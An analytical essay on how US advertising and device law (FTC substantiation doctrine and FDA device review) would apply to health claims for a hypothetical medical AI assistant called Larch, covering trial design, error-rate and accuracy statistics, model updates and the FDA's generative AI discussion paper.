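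The TruHeight case is a weak test of the trial requirement. Jennifer Adams, a lawyer at Amin Wasserman Gurnani, told NutraIngredients that the case doesn't necessarily depend on the 2022 guidance, because the company had boldly claimed proof from a study whose results were too weak to support the claims. That seems right, since the commissioners' statement does not cite the guidance and the study would probably have failed under the 1998 version too. The case doesn't show what the FTC would do about a large, careful study that wasn't randomized, which is the kind of evidence an AI company is more likely to have.

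### Randomizing an AI assistant

To test the claim that people who ask Larch first get well sooner, researchers could recruit people who have just developed a symptom and randomly give half of them access to Larch. For a tool that doctors use, it would usually be better to randomize whole clinics, because a doctor who learns something from Larch will remember it when treating patients in the comparison group.

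A placebo is harder to design. The equivalent of a sugar pill would be a chatbot that sounds helpful but gives useless advice, and researchers could not ethically offer that to someone who might be seriously ill. The natural comparison is usual care, or whatever people would otherwise do, such as calling a nurse line, searching the web or waiting. Participants would know which group they were in, but researchers could hide this from the people who judge the outcomes. In the POM case, the FTC required double-blinding only where it was feasible, so the lack of it should not be a barrier here.

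Usual care now often includes another AI system, which makes a benefit harder to detect. Suppose 80% of the Larch group and 40% of the comparison group use an assistant, and all the assistants are equally good. The difference between the groups will be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 times the real effect of using one. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so this trial would need about six times as many people as one in which everybody followed their assignment. Excluding the people who didn't follow their assignment could bias the result, because they may differ in other ways from those who did. FTC staff expect researchers to analyze all participants in the groups to which they were originally assigned.

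The outcome should be something that matters to patients, such as days until recovery, hospital admissions or serious conditions missed. Researchers also have to choose it in advance. The staff describe a brain stimulation device that improved one of eight measures of depression in a trial, and conclude that the seller can't rely on that result. With eight independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, a useless device has about a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant difference on at least one.

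### Claims that a trial can and can't test

Randomized trials are best suited to claims of benefit, because these are claims about cause and effect. A claim that only reports a test score needs just an honest record of the exam, so random assignment would add nothing.

An accuracy claim needs a different kind of study, such as the comparison of mole ratings with biopsy results that would probably satisfy the melanoma settlements. Every participant gets both a rating and a biopsy, so the study needs no comparison group. The 2022 guidance doesn't settle whether accuracy claims need anything more. Its preface mentions diagnostic tests, but the guidance gives no example of an accuracy claim about one.

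People who favor trials could reply that nobody wants a diagnosis for its own sake, so an advertisement for an accurate diagnostic tool also promises better health. This will often be true of advertising aimed at patients, such as Mole Detective's. But greater accuracy does not always improve health, because a more sensitive test may find tumors that would never have caused trouble. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to radiologists and claims only that the tool finds more tumors should need a good accuracy study, but it should need a trial if it also claims that patients live longer.

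The same distinction applies to superiority claims. Researchers can give Larch and doctors the same cases to test a claim by Larch's maker that it diagnoses more accurately than doctors. To test a claim that patients do better with Larch than with a doctor, they would have to randomly assign patients to one or the other.

### Trials that outlast the model

A trial can outlast the product it tests. Thompson Medical sold much the same cream year after year, but Larch's maker may replace its model every few months and change its instructions and search tools in between. The results may then describe an assistant that nobody can use anymore. FTC staff expect evidence to be relevant to the product on sale. In one of their examples, a company can't rely solely on trials of another plant extract if it makes its own by a different method and the chemical profile is significantly different. If the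 FTC treated every new model like a new extract, companies might never be able to advertise a real benefit. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about requiring two trials.

How long a trial takes depends heavily on the outcome it measures. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group as roughly 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates in the two groups. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The table applies the formula to invented rates for Larch, assuming that 1,000 people join each week and researchers follow each person for 30 days.

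| Outcome | Without Larch | With Larch | Total people needed | Time to last follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeking the wrong level of care | 20% | 15% | 1,800 | 6 weeks |
| Hospital admission | 5% | 4% | 13,500 | 18 weeks |
| Serious harm | 1% | 0.8% | 70,000 | 74 weeks |

Planning, ethical review and analysis would add to these times, and so would the use of other AI systems by people in the comparison group. Still, a trial measuring where people seek care could finish while the model is on sale, though one measuring serious harm probably could not.

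One way around this is to test the workflow instead of the model. Suppose Larch drafts replies to patients' messages and a nurse checks each one before sending it. A clinic could randomize patients to this service or its ordinary one, and the company could advertise the result for the service. When the company changes the model, the nurse and the rules for urgent cases stay in place. The argument that the result still applies is convincing if the nurse catches most errors, but much less so if the nurse approves nearly everything, because the result then depends on the model.

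Another option is a bridging study, a smaller study that connects a new version of a product to the trial of an old one. The TruHeight order allows something similar for supplements. The company can rely on a trial of an "Essentially Equivalent Product," with the same active ingredients in the same form and dose, if it proves the equivalence. No one can list a model's active ingredients, so an AI company would have to compare the behavior of the two versions instead. It could run both on the cases from the original trial and ask doctors to grade every answer that differs, with a limit on new errors set in advance.

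A bridging study, which tests a new model version on saved conversations, can miss rare errors. If doctors find no dangerous answers in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Saved conversations are also an imperfect test because the new version might have asked the patient different questions and received different answers. Bridging therefore works better for a small update than for a new generation of model.

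Companies can also run faster trials inside health systems. Patient record software can randomly assign clinics or patients, and researchers can take admissions and later diagnoses from the same records without arranging extra visits. A large system might enroll far more than 1,000 people a week. This approach suits tools for doctors better than general assistants, whose users may have records with many different providers or no doctor at all. To test general assistants, researchers would have to recruit volunteers and ask them what happened, which is slower and leaves gaps when people stop answering.

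If none of this is practical, a company can follow the D.C. Circuit's advice and claim less. Larch's maker could advertise that people who used an earlier version in a 2026 trial were more likely to seek the right level of care, and disclose that it has not repeated the trial with the current version. The disclosure would have to appear where readers will see it, in type as large as the claim.

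## The view that evidence should fit the claim

Some lawyers and regulators think the proof a company needs should depend only on what it claims and what could go wrong if the claim is false. Under this standard, a company with modest evidence can make a modest claim. FTC law has worked roughly this way since 1972, so supporters, including lawyers for supplement companies, see themselves as defending settled law against the agency's own staff.

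### The Pfizer case

In its 1972 decision *In re Pfizer*, the FTC considered advertisements claiming that Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast." FTC staff argued that Pfizer needed well-controlled scientific tests before making these claims. The commissioners did not require such tests, but they did require a reasonable basis. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, explains that they thought the manufacturer should bear the risk that a product might not work as advertised, because the manufacturer can check before advertising. Depending on the claim, a company might rely on tests, medical literature or the informed judgment of experts. For some hazardous products, only scientific or medical tests would be enough.

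The commissioners dismissed the case against Pfizer. The company had tested Un-Burn for safety but had not tested whether it relieved pain in people. But it had evidence that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years, and the commissioners suggested that conflicting medical literature did not prove that Pfizer lacked a reasonable basis for its claim. Two months later, they required scientific tests for Firestone's claim that one of its tires was "safe." According to the Duke note, this is easy to explain because the claim was specific, drivers' safety depended on the tire, and Firestone had the best access to the evidence. AI companies also tend to have the best access, since they hold records of their systems' answers that outsiders can't see.

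The FTC's 1984 policy statement lists six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Lawyers call these the Pfizer factors, although the original 1972 list differed slightly and included how heavily consumers were likely to rely on the claim.

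### One model in two products

Suppose Larch's maker sells the same model in two products. One summarizes patients' notes for hospital doctors, and the company tells hospitals that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error. The other is a symptom checker for the public, which the company calls "90% accurate at spotting emergencies."

| Factor | Note summarizer for doctors | Symptom checker for the public |
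| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of claim | A precise error rate, which implies that someone measured it | A precise accuracy rate, which also suggests that users will be safer |
| Product | Drafts text for a doctor who can open the full record | Advises people who may have no training and nobody else to ask |
| Consequences of a false claim | Doctors check less, and a wrong dose or a missing allergy stays in the chart | Someone with a heart attack stays home, or healthy people crowd emergency rooms |
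| Benefits of a truthful claim | Hospitals know how much checking they need, and doctors save time | People without a doctor find out sooner that they need one |
| Cost of the evidence | Low for each summary, because the record is at hand, but a rare error takes a huge sample | High for each user, because researchers must find out what was really wrong |
| What experts would probably want | Doctors comparing a random sample of summaries with the records | A study of real users with confirmed diagnoses |

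The symptom checker seems to need stronger evidence than the summarizer, mainly because no doctor reviews its advice. But the case for a lower standard for the summarizer depends on doctors reading the record, and the 1-in-100,000 claim will probably lead hospitals that believe it to let doctors check less.

The factors can also conflict. Following up users of the symptom checker is expensive, and a good checker could greatly help people who have no doctor. The company could cite both points to argue for a lower standard on the product whose mistakes are more dangerous. The policy statement doesn't assign weights to the factors. In the pain cream and pomegranate juice cases, the FTC relied heavily on what experts in the field would require, and that is probably the best guide here too. Doctors have tested diagnostic tools against confirmed diagnoses for decades, and they can test a chatbot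 the same way.

### The lawyers' case against a general trial rule

*FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, published by the law firm Keller and Heckman in June 2026, argues that the FTC staff's 2022 guidance skips both the Pfizer factors and what experts in the field think. The firm reviewed the eight court cases that the staff cite for their position on trials. Half concerned claims to treat diseases such as cancer. Others involved a drink that supposedly replaced gastric bypass surgery and a product for reversing gray hair. According to the firm, the court in each case found that the seller had made a very strong claim, and the court then asked what proof experts would want. Such cases give little support for requiring a trial before a company says that something "supports heart health."

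The firm also points out that the FDA can accept drug studies that compare treated patients with untreated ones, or with patients from the past. In its view, FTC staff require stronger evidence for a vitamin than the FDA requires for a prescription drug. Such studies are relevant to AI because a hospital that adopts Larch can easily compare patients treated before and after the change. That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, since other things at the hospital may also have changed, but it is much better than a benchmark score for supporting a claim about patients.

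Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022) relies on a 2015 decision in which a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Bayer against the government. Bayer had advertised that a probiotic helped defend against occasional constipation, diarrhea, gas and bloating. It had clinical studies of various designs, which its two experts considered adequate, but the government's expert wanted a randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of the exact product. FTC staff play the case down as a dispute over an older order against Bayer, but as Kelley Drye notes, that order used the same definition of competent and reliable scientific evidence. The firm had an interest in the question, since it was defending another supplement maker, Quincy Bioscience, against the FTC at the time, but its point about the definition is correct.

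The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business legal group, argues that the seller of an antiseptic bandage can say without testing that it reduces the risk of infection, because everyone knows that a bandage keeps dirt out of a cut. This argument would cover simple medical software, such as a program that warns a doctor when two drugs on a list interact badly. It does not fit Larch well, because nobody can tell from the way a language model works whether it will help or harm a given patient, so its maker has to test it.

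The advertising industry's reviewers have moved toward the staff's position. In May 2026 the National Advertising Review Board, which hears appeals from the National Advertising Division, endorsed the staff's 2022 guidance in a case about Niagen Bioscience and said that most health-benefit claims need randomized trials. Keller and Heckman say the FTC had not based any enforcement action on the guidance by then. For now, an AI company seems more likely to be held to the strict rule before the industry board, where it can refuse to take part, than in court.

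### NextMed

Supporters of a flexible standard found some encouragement in the FTC's case against NextMed, which sold online memberships for access to doctors who could prescribe weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. NextMed advertised that its members lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight. According to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program*, the FTC alleged that the company did not know what its members weighed when they joined, which drugs they got or how long they took them.

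NextMed settled for $150,000, and the commissioners approved the final order 2–0 in December 2025, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Finalizes Deceptive Advertising, Cancellation, and Review Practices Settlement with Telehealth Company*. The order requires "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about average or typical results. Its definition of that phrase closely follows the usual one for health claims and names no type of test. The order against Workado, the AI-text detector company, also leaves the type of test open. Kelley Drye described the NextMed terms as a return to a less prescriptive standard. Covington's *FTC Targets Weight Loss Membership Program* (2025) was less reassuring for advertisers, concluding that the agency had reconfirmed its interest in proof for health claims.

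Both readings are fair, but the order is weak evidence of a general change. "Members lost 53 pounds on average" reports what happened to members, so good records would be the natural proof. A randomized trial would test whether the membership caused the loss, which is a different claim. TruHeight, by contrast, advertised that its supplements made children taller, and its 2026 settlement with the FTC required randomized trials wherever experts would generally require them. The agency can defend both orders by pointing to the difference in the claims. Larch's maker should be careful about taking the NextMed route, though. If it advertised that users recovered in five days on average, complete records might support the number, but many readers would conclude that Larch had sped up users' recovery, which the records can't show.

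### Reading the melanoma advertisements

Fitting evidence to a claim requires first deciding what the claim is, and the FTC's commissioners disagreed about this in the melanoma app cases. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) agreed with the majority that the sellers had claimed, without adequate evidence, that their apps judged moles better than users could with the ABCDE checklist, a standard list of warning signs such as asymmetry and uneven borders. She would have supported a case limited to that claim.

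The majority thought the advertisements also promised an assessment as accurate as a dermatologist's. Ohlhausen replied that the sellers had never said so, had presented the apps as an aid to self-examination, and had stressed regular visits to a dermatologist. The complaints accused the sellers of promising accurate analysis, and she asked, "Accurate compared to what?" She also cited the FTC's own rule from the pain cream case, that when an advertisement sends conflicting messages, the agency should not find an implied claim in it without outside evidence that people reasonably read it that way.

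The amount of proof needed depended on which claim the company had made. To show that an app beats an unaided user, a company could compare people's judgments of their own moles, and the app's, with biopsy results. To show that it matches a dermatologist, the study would need to include dermatologists, and the app would have to perform much better. Ohlhausen feared that the orders could be read as demanding the second kind of proof from a company that had made only the first kind of claim. The FTC often writes orders broader than the violation, which lawyers call fencing in. She argued that fencing in works by covering more products or conduct and should not raise the level of proof.

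Her question is a good one to ask of almost any medical AI advertisement. Her answer is less convincing, because people who get a "low risk" rating on their phones may take it as a diagnosis regardless of the rest of the advertisement. Neither side cited a survey of what users had understood. Such a survey would cost far less than a clinical study, and an AI company could run one before deciding on its wording.

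The majority agreed with her in principle that the evidence required should depend on the claim. In its example, if tests show that an app is accurate 60% of the time, the seller may advertise 60% accuracy, provided that the advertising doesn't suggest anything stronger. However, accuracy and error rates are harder to support and to understand than they look.

### One severe error in 100,000

Larch's error rate for hospitals is the one that Pieces advertised before its settlement with Texas. Suppose doctors compare a random sample of *n* summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. The true rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the doctors may have been lucky. The chance of finding no errors in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

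(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For very small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. To bring that down to 1 in 100,000, the doctors would have to check about 300,000 summaries. At three minutes each, this would take 15,000 hours, or seven or eight people working full-time for a year. If they found one severe error, the company would need about 475,000 summaries to support the same claim.

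Only the summaries that someone has checked count toward the sample, even if a company has produced millions. The sample also has to resemble the work that the claim covers. If all 300,000 checked summaries came from one hospital's routine surgery patients, the company would have learned little about intensive care, where records are longer and more complicated.

The checkers will also miss some errors. If they miss a share *m* of the severe ones, the company needs to check 300,000 ÷ (1 − *m*) summaries, which is 375,000 if they miss a fifth and 600,000 if they miss half. The company can estimate *m* by planting known errors and counting how many the checkers catch. Using another AI model as the checker would make the work affordable, but a model with the same weaknesses as Larch may overlook the same mistakes. If it missed nine in ten, the company would need to check 3 million summaries.

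Whether the claim is true also depends on what "severe" means. Suppose the checkers find 40 made-up statements in 300,000 summaries. Twelve would have changed a patient's treatment, but probably none would have killed anyone. If "severe" means likely to kill, the company has found no severe errors, and its claim holds. If it means likely to change treatment, the rate is 4 in 100,000, four times the maximum it advertised. And if the company counts only made-up statements, a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy would count as error-free.

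A company that can't afford all this could check 3,000 summaries. If it found no severe errors, it could tell hospitals that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 and explain what it counted as severe. This figure would be less impressive, but hospitals could use it for planning.

### Ninety percent accurate

The symptom checker's claim has a different problem. Suppose the company has good evidence, from a careful study, that the checker flags 90% of users who have an emergency (90% sensitivity) and reassures 90% of those who don't (90% specificity). But suppose only 1% of users have an emergency, a share that doctors call the prevalence.

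Among 10,000 users, 100 have an emergency, and the checker flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 don't, but the checker wrongly flags 10% of them, or 990 people. It sends out 1,080 warnings in all, and only 90 are right:

90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

Someone who reads "90% accurate" and then gets a warning will probably think the chance of an emergency is about 90%, when it is about 8%. Reassurance from the checker is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 8,920 people it reassures, or about 1 in 900, have an emergency. However, one of those 10 may die because of the false reassurance.

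The share of the checker's warnings that are right depends on how common emergencies are among the people who use it. Half of the warnings would be right in a clinic where 10% of patients have an emergency, but 90% would be right in a study where half of the cases were emergencies. A company could therefore mislead the public by advertising the 90% figure, even if it ran the study honestly.

The word "accurate" makes this worse. A program that told all 10,000 users not to worry would be right 99% of the time and would miss every emergency. For the same reason, the melanoma majority's example of a 60% accuracy claim leaves out the information a buyer most needs. Larch's maker could fit its claim to its evidence by saying that the checker catches about 9 in 10 emergencies and that, for people like its usual users, about 11 in 12 warnings are false alarms. A user could act sensibly on that claim.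 The warning may still be worth having, because a call to a nurse does far less harm than an untreated heart attack.

### Letting companies choose their evidence

Critics object that a flexible standard leaves too much to the advertiser. Larch's maker could test the symptom checker on five sets of cases, publish the best result and hire an expert to call it adequate. It could also define "severe" after seeing the errors. Since FTC investigations are usually private and often end in settlements, the next company learns little about what evidence the FTC considers adequate.

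Honest companies suffer too, because they can't find out in advance how much evidence will be enough. The Duke note argued in 1973 that an advertiser has to decide how much each factor matters and weigh its evidence accordingly, while the FTC can do the same and reach the opposite result. The complaint is justified, though stricter rules don't remove the problem. Kelley Drye makes much the same criticism of the 2022 guidance, in which staff list many features of a good trial without explaining how they will weigh a trial that lacks some of them.

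Supporters of a flexible standard can answer much of this objection by settling some matters beforehand. The FTC, or an industry body, could publish the minimum evidence it expects for each kind of claim:

- For a test-score claim, the company would name the exam and the model version, report every attempt, and check whether the questions were in the training data.
- For an accuracy claim, it would test a random sample of real uses against confirmed answers, and report missed cases and false alarms separately.
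- For a superiority claim, it would give the system and its comparator the same cases and describe the conditions under which each worked.
- For a benefit claim, it would compare people who used the system with similar people who didn't, normally by random assignment.

The last minimum restores much of the trial rule that the supplement lawyers oppose, but only for claims that promise better health. It should also allow exceptions, because a fixed minimum for AI could suppress truthful claims. The D.C. Circuit narrowed the order against POM because a fixed requirement of two trials could have that effect. A company that wanted to use other evidence could publish its reasons.

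Companies would also have to disclose how they ran their tests, including who the patients were, how common the condition was among them, what counted as an error and who did the checking. The FTC has some experience with disclosure. In 1971 it began demanding proof from major advertisers, often from a whole industry at once. According to the Duke note, the main purpose was to inform consumers, and the FTC assumed that individuals and consumer groups would study the documents and put pressure on companies with weak evidence. By 1984 the agency had concluded that these industry-wide rounds were costly and helped enforcement little or no more than separate requests did, so it ended them. Few patients would read a study of 300,000 summaries, but hospital purchasing departments, researchers and rival companies might, and they are in a better position to complain.

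Where a buyer can't realistically check a claim, as with Larch's error rate, a rule could also require the company to hire an independent auditor. Texas let Pieces choose between explaining its figures and having an auditor assess them. A stricter rule would require both. The company would still pay the auditor, which is a conflict of interest, so it would help if the auditor drew the sample itself and defined "severe" before seeing any errors.

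### When the model changes

The published minimums would also need an expiry rule for evidence about models that are no longer on sale. The commissioners in the Pfizer decision included a version of this rule in a footnote, warning that a company relying only on information from its competitors has no reasonable basis unless the earlier tests involved an identical combination of ingredients. The Duke note raised the concern that this would hurt small manufacturers that couldn't afford their own tests.

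The industry's reviewers still take this view. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division considered a chocolate called Zen-X, which contains saffron, L-theanine and kanna. *Alice Mushrooms case tests limits of ingredient substantiation* (Stern, 2026) reports that the Division found the evidence on saffron supported only a qualified claim about feeling calm, and the evidence on the other two ingredients was too weak to support broader claims for the chocolate. The Division's assistant director said "there needs to be a good fit between the claims and support."

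Many medical AI companies build their products on a larger developer's model, so they are in much the same position as the chocolate maker. The model is one ingredient, to which the company adds its own instructions, a collection of medical sources for the model to search, and a connection to the hospital's records. Any of these can introduce errors or prevent them. The developer's exam score is evidence about the model alone, so the company can't use it to prove that its own product is accurate, even if the score is genuine.

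The same logic applies to earlier versions of a company's own product. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide for marketers, advises companies to keep watching for new research that may affect the support for their claims. Evidence about an AI product can also go out of date because the product itself has changed. A simple rule would be that an accuracy claim expires when the company changes the model, its instructions or the sources it searches, unless the company has tested the new version. The company could still report the old result as applying to the old version.

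Under that rule, a claim like Larch's 1 in 100,000 would be very hard to maintain. If the company replaced the model every four months, it would need more than 20 people checking summaries full-time for the whole four months. A quick check of 3,000 summaries would reveal a very high error rate, but it could not support the old figure, because it can't rule out a rate just below 1 in 1,000. Combining samples from several versions doesn't solve the problem either, because that assumes the versions are equally good.

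The company could save some work with a bridging study, running the new version on the 300,000 records it had already checked and comparing the statements in each pair of summaries. If the old summaries had no severe errors and 95% of the new ones made the same factual statements, the checkers would have to read only the other 15,000. The company would need a reliable way to tell a change of wording from a change of fact, and would have to test that method too.

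## The view that a medical claim should bring device review

A company that makes software for spotting tumors on mammograms normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and the FDA publishes a summary of what the software is for and how it performed in tests. Larch's maker needs no permission, although some people will ask the assistant about a lump in the breast. Supporters of device review would apply the same requirements to an assistant whenever a company promotes it for medical use. They want a regulator to review the evidence first, instead of letting the company judge it and checking later, if at all.

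US law already goes part of the way, because what a company says about its software can make the software a medical device.

### How words make a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. A flat wooden stick is a device when a company sells it for holding down a patient's tongue, but not when it is sold as a craft supply.

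Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA determines a product's intended use from the maker's "objective intent," which is the intent shown by evidence, regardless of what executives privately had in mind. That evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken remarks by company representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The FDA may also consider a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. Since 2021, the regulation has specified that an authorized or exempted device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it in another way. This protection doesn't cover products that the FDA has never authorized or exempted.

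Larch's maker could describe the same model in three ways:

| What the company says | Probable status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Larch explains what can cause a lingering cough." | Not a device | It offers general information, as a medical encyclopedia does |
| "Larch suggests causes of a patient's cough to doctors and shows the studies behind each one." | Probably not a device | Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions |
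| "Larch tells you whether your cough is pneumonia." | Device | It promises a patient the diagnosis of a disease |

A product's design can be evidence of a medical purpose even when the company words its claims carefully. For example, the company might publish only the encyclopedia sentence but design Larch to ask for the user's temperature and breathing rate and then recommend an antibiotic.

### Decision support and wellness

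The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exclusion for doctors' software. Software qualifies only if it displays or analyzes medical information, gives its recommendations to a health care professional, and lets that professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software. The exclusion therefore never covers advice to patients. The software also must not analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a sensor. Larch would lose the exclusion if its maker promoted it for reading chest X-rays, and probably also for analyzing recordings of a cough.

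The condition about independent review is hard to apply to a language model. Larch can list five studies under its answer for a doctor to read, but the answer may not be based on them. A doctor treating a stroke may also have no time to read them.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. It had previously expected software excluded from the device rules to offer a doctor several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is an enforcement decision, which a later FDA could reverse. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency still considers whether software supports a professional's judgment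 or replaces it.

Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. In a second guidance that January, the FDA widened its related policy on low-risk wellness products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now qualify if the company offers the number only for wellness and doesn't use it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened the wellness rules but had not changed how it regulates AI that counts as a device.

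General-purpose chatbots have mostly stayed outside device review because their makers market them for general use and disclaim a medical purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions and added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. The FDA has shown little interest in challenging such disclaimers. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said in January 2026 that companies may offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information.

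### Warning letters

When the FDA believes a company is selling an unauthorized device, it often sends a warning letter that lists the alleged violations and asks for a reply. The letter gives the agency's opinion, which no court has reviewed.

In February 2025 the FDA wrote to Exer Labs about Exer Scan, AI software that analyzes how people move. The company had treated it as a type of device exempt from review, but promoted it for screening, diagnosing and treating disorders of the muscles, joints and nerves. The FDA concluded that this use went beyond the exemption.

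The FDA's July 2025 letter to WHOOP depended less on wording. WHOOP's wristband gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, which the company called a wellness feature. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a disclaimer did not change this. WHOOP publicly disagreed. Six months later, the FDA's revised wellness guidance allowed some estimates of this kind, although the wristband's function had changed little.

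In October 2021 the FDA sent a warning letter to Owlet, which sold a sock that measured babies' pulse and oxygen levels and alerted parents to abnormal readings. Owlet stopped selling the sock in the United States and submitted a successor for review. The FDA authorized it in November 2023, giving parents a product with tested alarms and a defined purpose about two years after the warning.

All three companies sold a product with a few recognizable functions. Larch's maker could more easily argue that medicine is one subject among thousands.

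### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, describes how the agency might review devices that contain generative AI. It includes 26 questions for the public.

The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong answer. The software might only give information, such as a heart-disease risk score, or it might direct the user to do something, such as go to an emergency room. More independent software might act under a clinician's supervision or entirely on its own.

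*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries low risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries high risk, though both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own ranks lower in risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The agency would also examine whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with instructions.

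The FDA is considering a presale assessment loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. The company would start with benchmarking, which means testing the software on prepared questions and cases. It would test the finished product, with all its instructions and safeguards, because a score for the underlying model alone would not be enough. The FDA lists ten things to measure, including whether the software recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose when users try to manipulate it, calculates doses correctly, and performs equally well for people with different accents. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency room would count as a failure. The symptom checker from the previous section, which gave about 11 false warnings for each correct one, would probably do poorly on that measure.

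According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the company would set the scoring rules and the passing standard in advance. The graders, including any AI systems, would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer. The company could not then pick the best of several tests or change the passing standard afterward.

The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five approaches, and the right-hand column below gives the strongest advertising claim each could support.

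| Approach | What researchers do | What Larch's maker could then claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | Run Larch on information from past patients | A rate of correct answers on cases like those |
| Shadow deployment | Run Larch in a working clinic, with its answers hidden from the staff | A rate of correct answers on that clinic's current patients |
| Standardized patients | Have trained actors consult Larch | Success at drawing out the facts of a scripted illness |
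| Clinician adjudication | Have doctors judge Larch's answers on real cases | The share of answers that doctors found acceptable |
| Prospective study | Follow patients whose care involves Larch | Better health, if the study assigned patients at random and measured it |

The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. People who favor randomized trials could object that the agency would let a diagnostic chatbot onto the market with less evidence than the FTC expects for a vitamin's health claims. The comparison is only partly fair, since the FDA would be reviewing a particular use and the FTC judges a promise of better health. That difference also means authorization would not substantiate everything the company might want to say. A company could legally sell a device authorized on the basis of shadow deployment, but the claim that "patients recover faster with Larch" would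 still be unsupported.

### After the sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. A company might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, is more doubtful. *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept data from after sale in place of data from before sale, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

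Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for evidence about common mistakes but a poor one for evidence about rare, severe ones. Suppose Larch has a million medical conversations a month and clinicians review 1,000 of them. If the share of poor answers rises from 2% to 5%, the reviewers will find about 50 instead of 20 and notice within a month. If a dangerous error occurs once in 10,000 conversations, they will find one every ten months on average, and by then about 1,000 users will have received dangerous advice. Reviewers could do better by concentrating on risky conversations, such as those that mention chest pain, but they would have to know which ones are risky.

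Changes to the model raise a related problem, which the FDA partly addresses with the predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result the new version must reach. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency accepted its first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress gave it express authority to do so.

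If Larch were a device, its maker could plan to update its library of medical guidelines every month and rerun the same 2,000 cases each time. That would deal with outdated evidence in a more orderly way than anything in FTC law. It works less well for a company that builds on another developer's model, because the developer may change it without warning and in ways nobody planned for. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes.

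It also suggests voluntary master files, in which a model developer could give the FDA confidential information, such as where its training data came from and how the model fails on health questions. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers may have little incentive to disclose. Even a full file would do little to help hospitals or rival companies check an advertised claim, because it would be confidential.

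### What the paper leaves open

The FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. Covington calls this a critical threshold question for many developers, and it matters most for general-purpose assistants. The two axes rate the risk of Larch's advice on insulin if Larch is a device, but a company that thinks its assistant is not a device can ignore them.

The agency also does not say how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. On its page for the paper, the FDA declines to say whether the paper's ideas fit within its current legal powers. The paper is not even draft guidance. Covington points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance years later. It expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months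 or years.

### What the comments asked for

The public had until October 19 to respond. More than 500 comments came in, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

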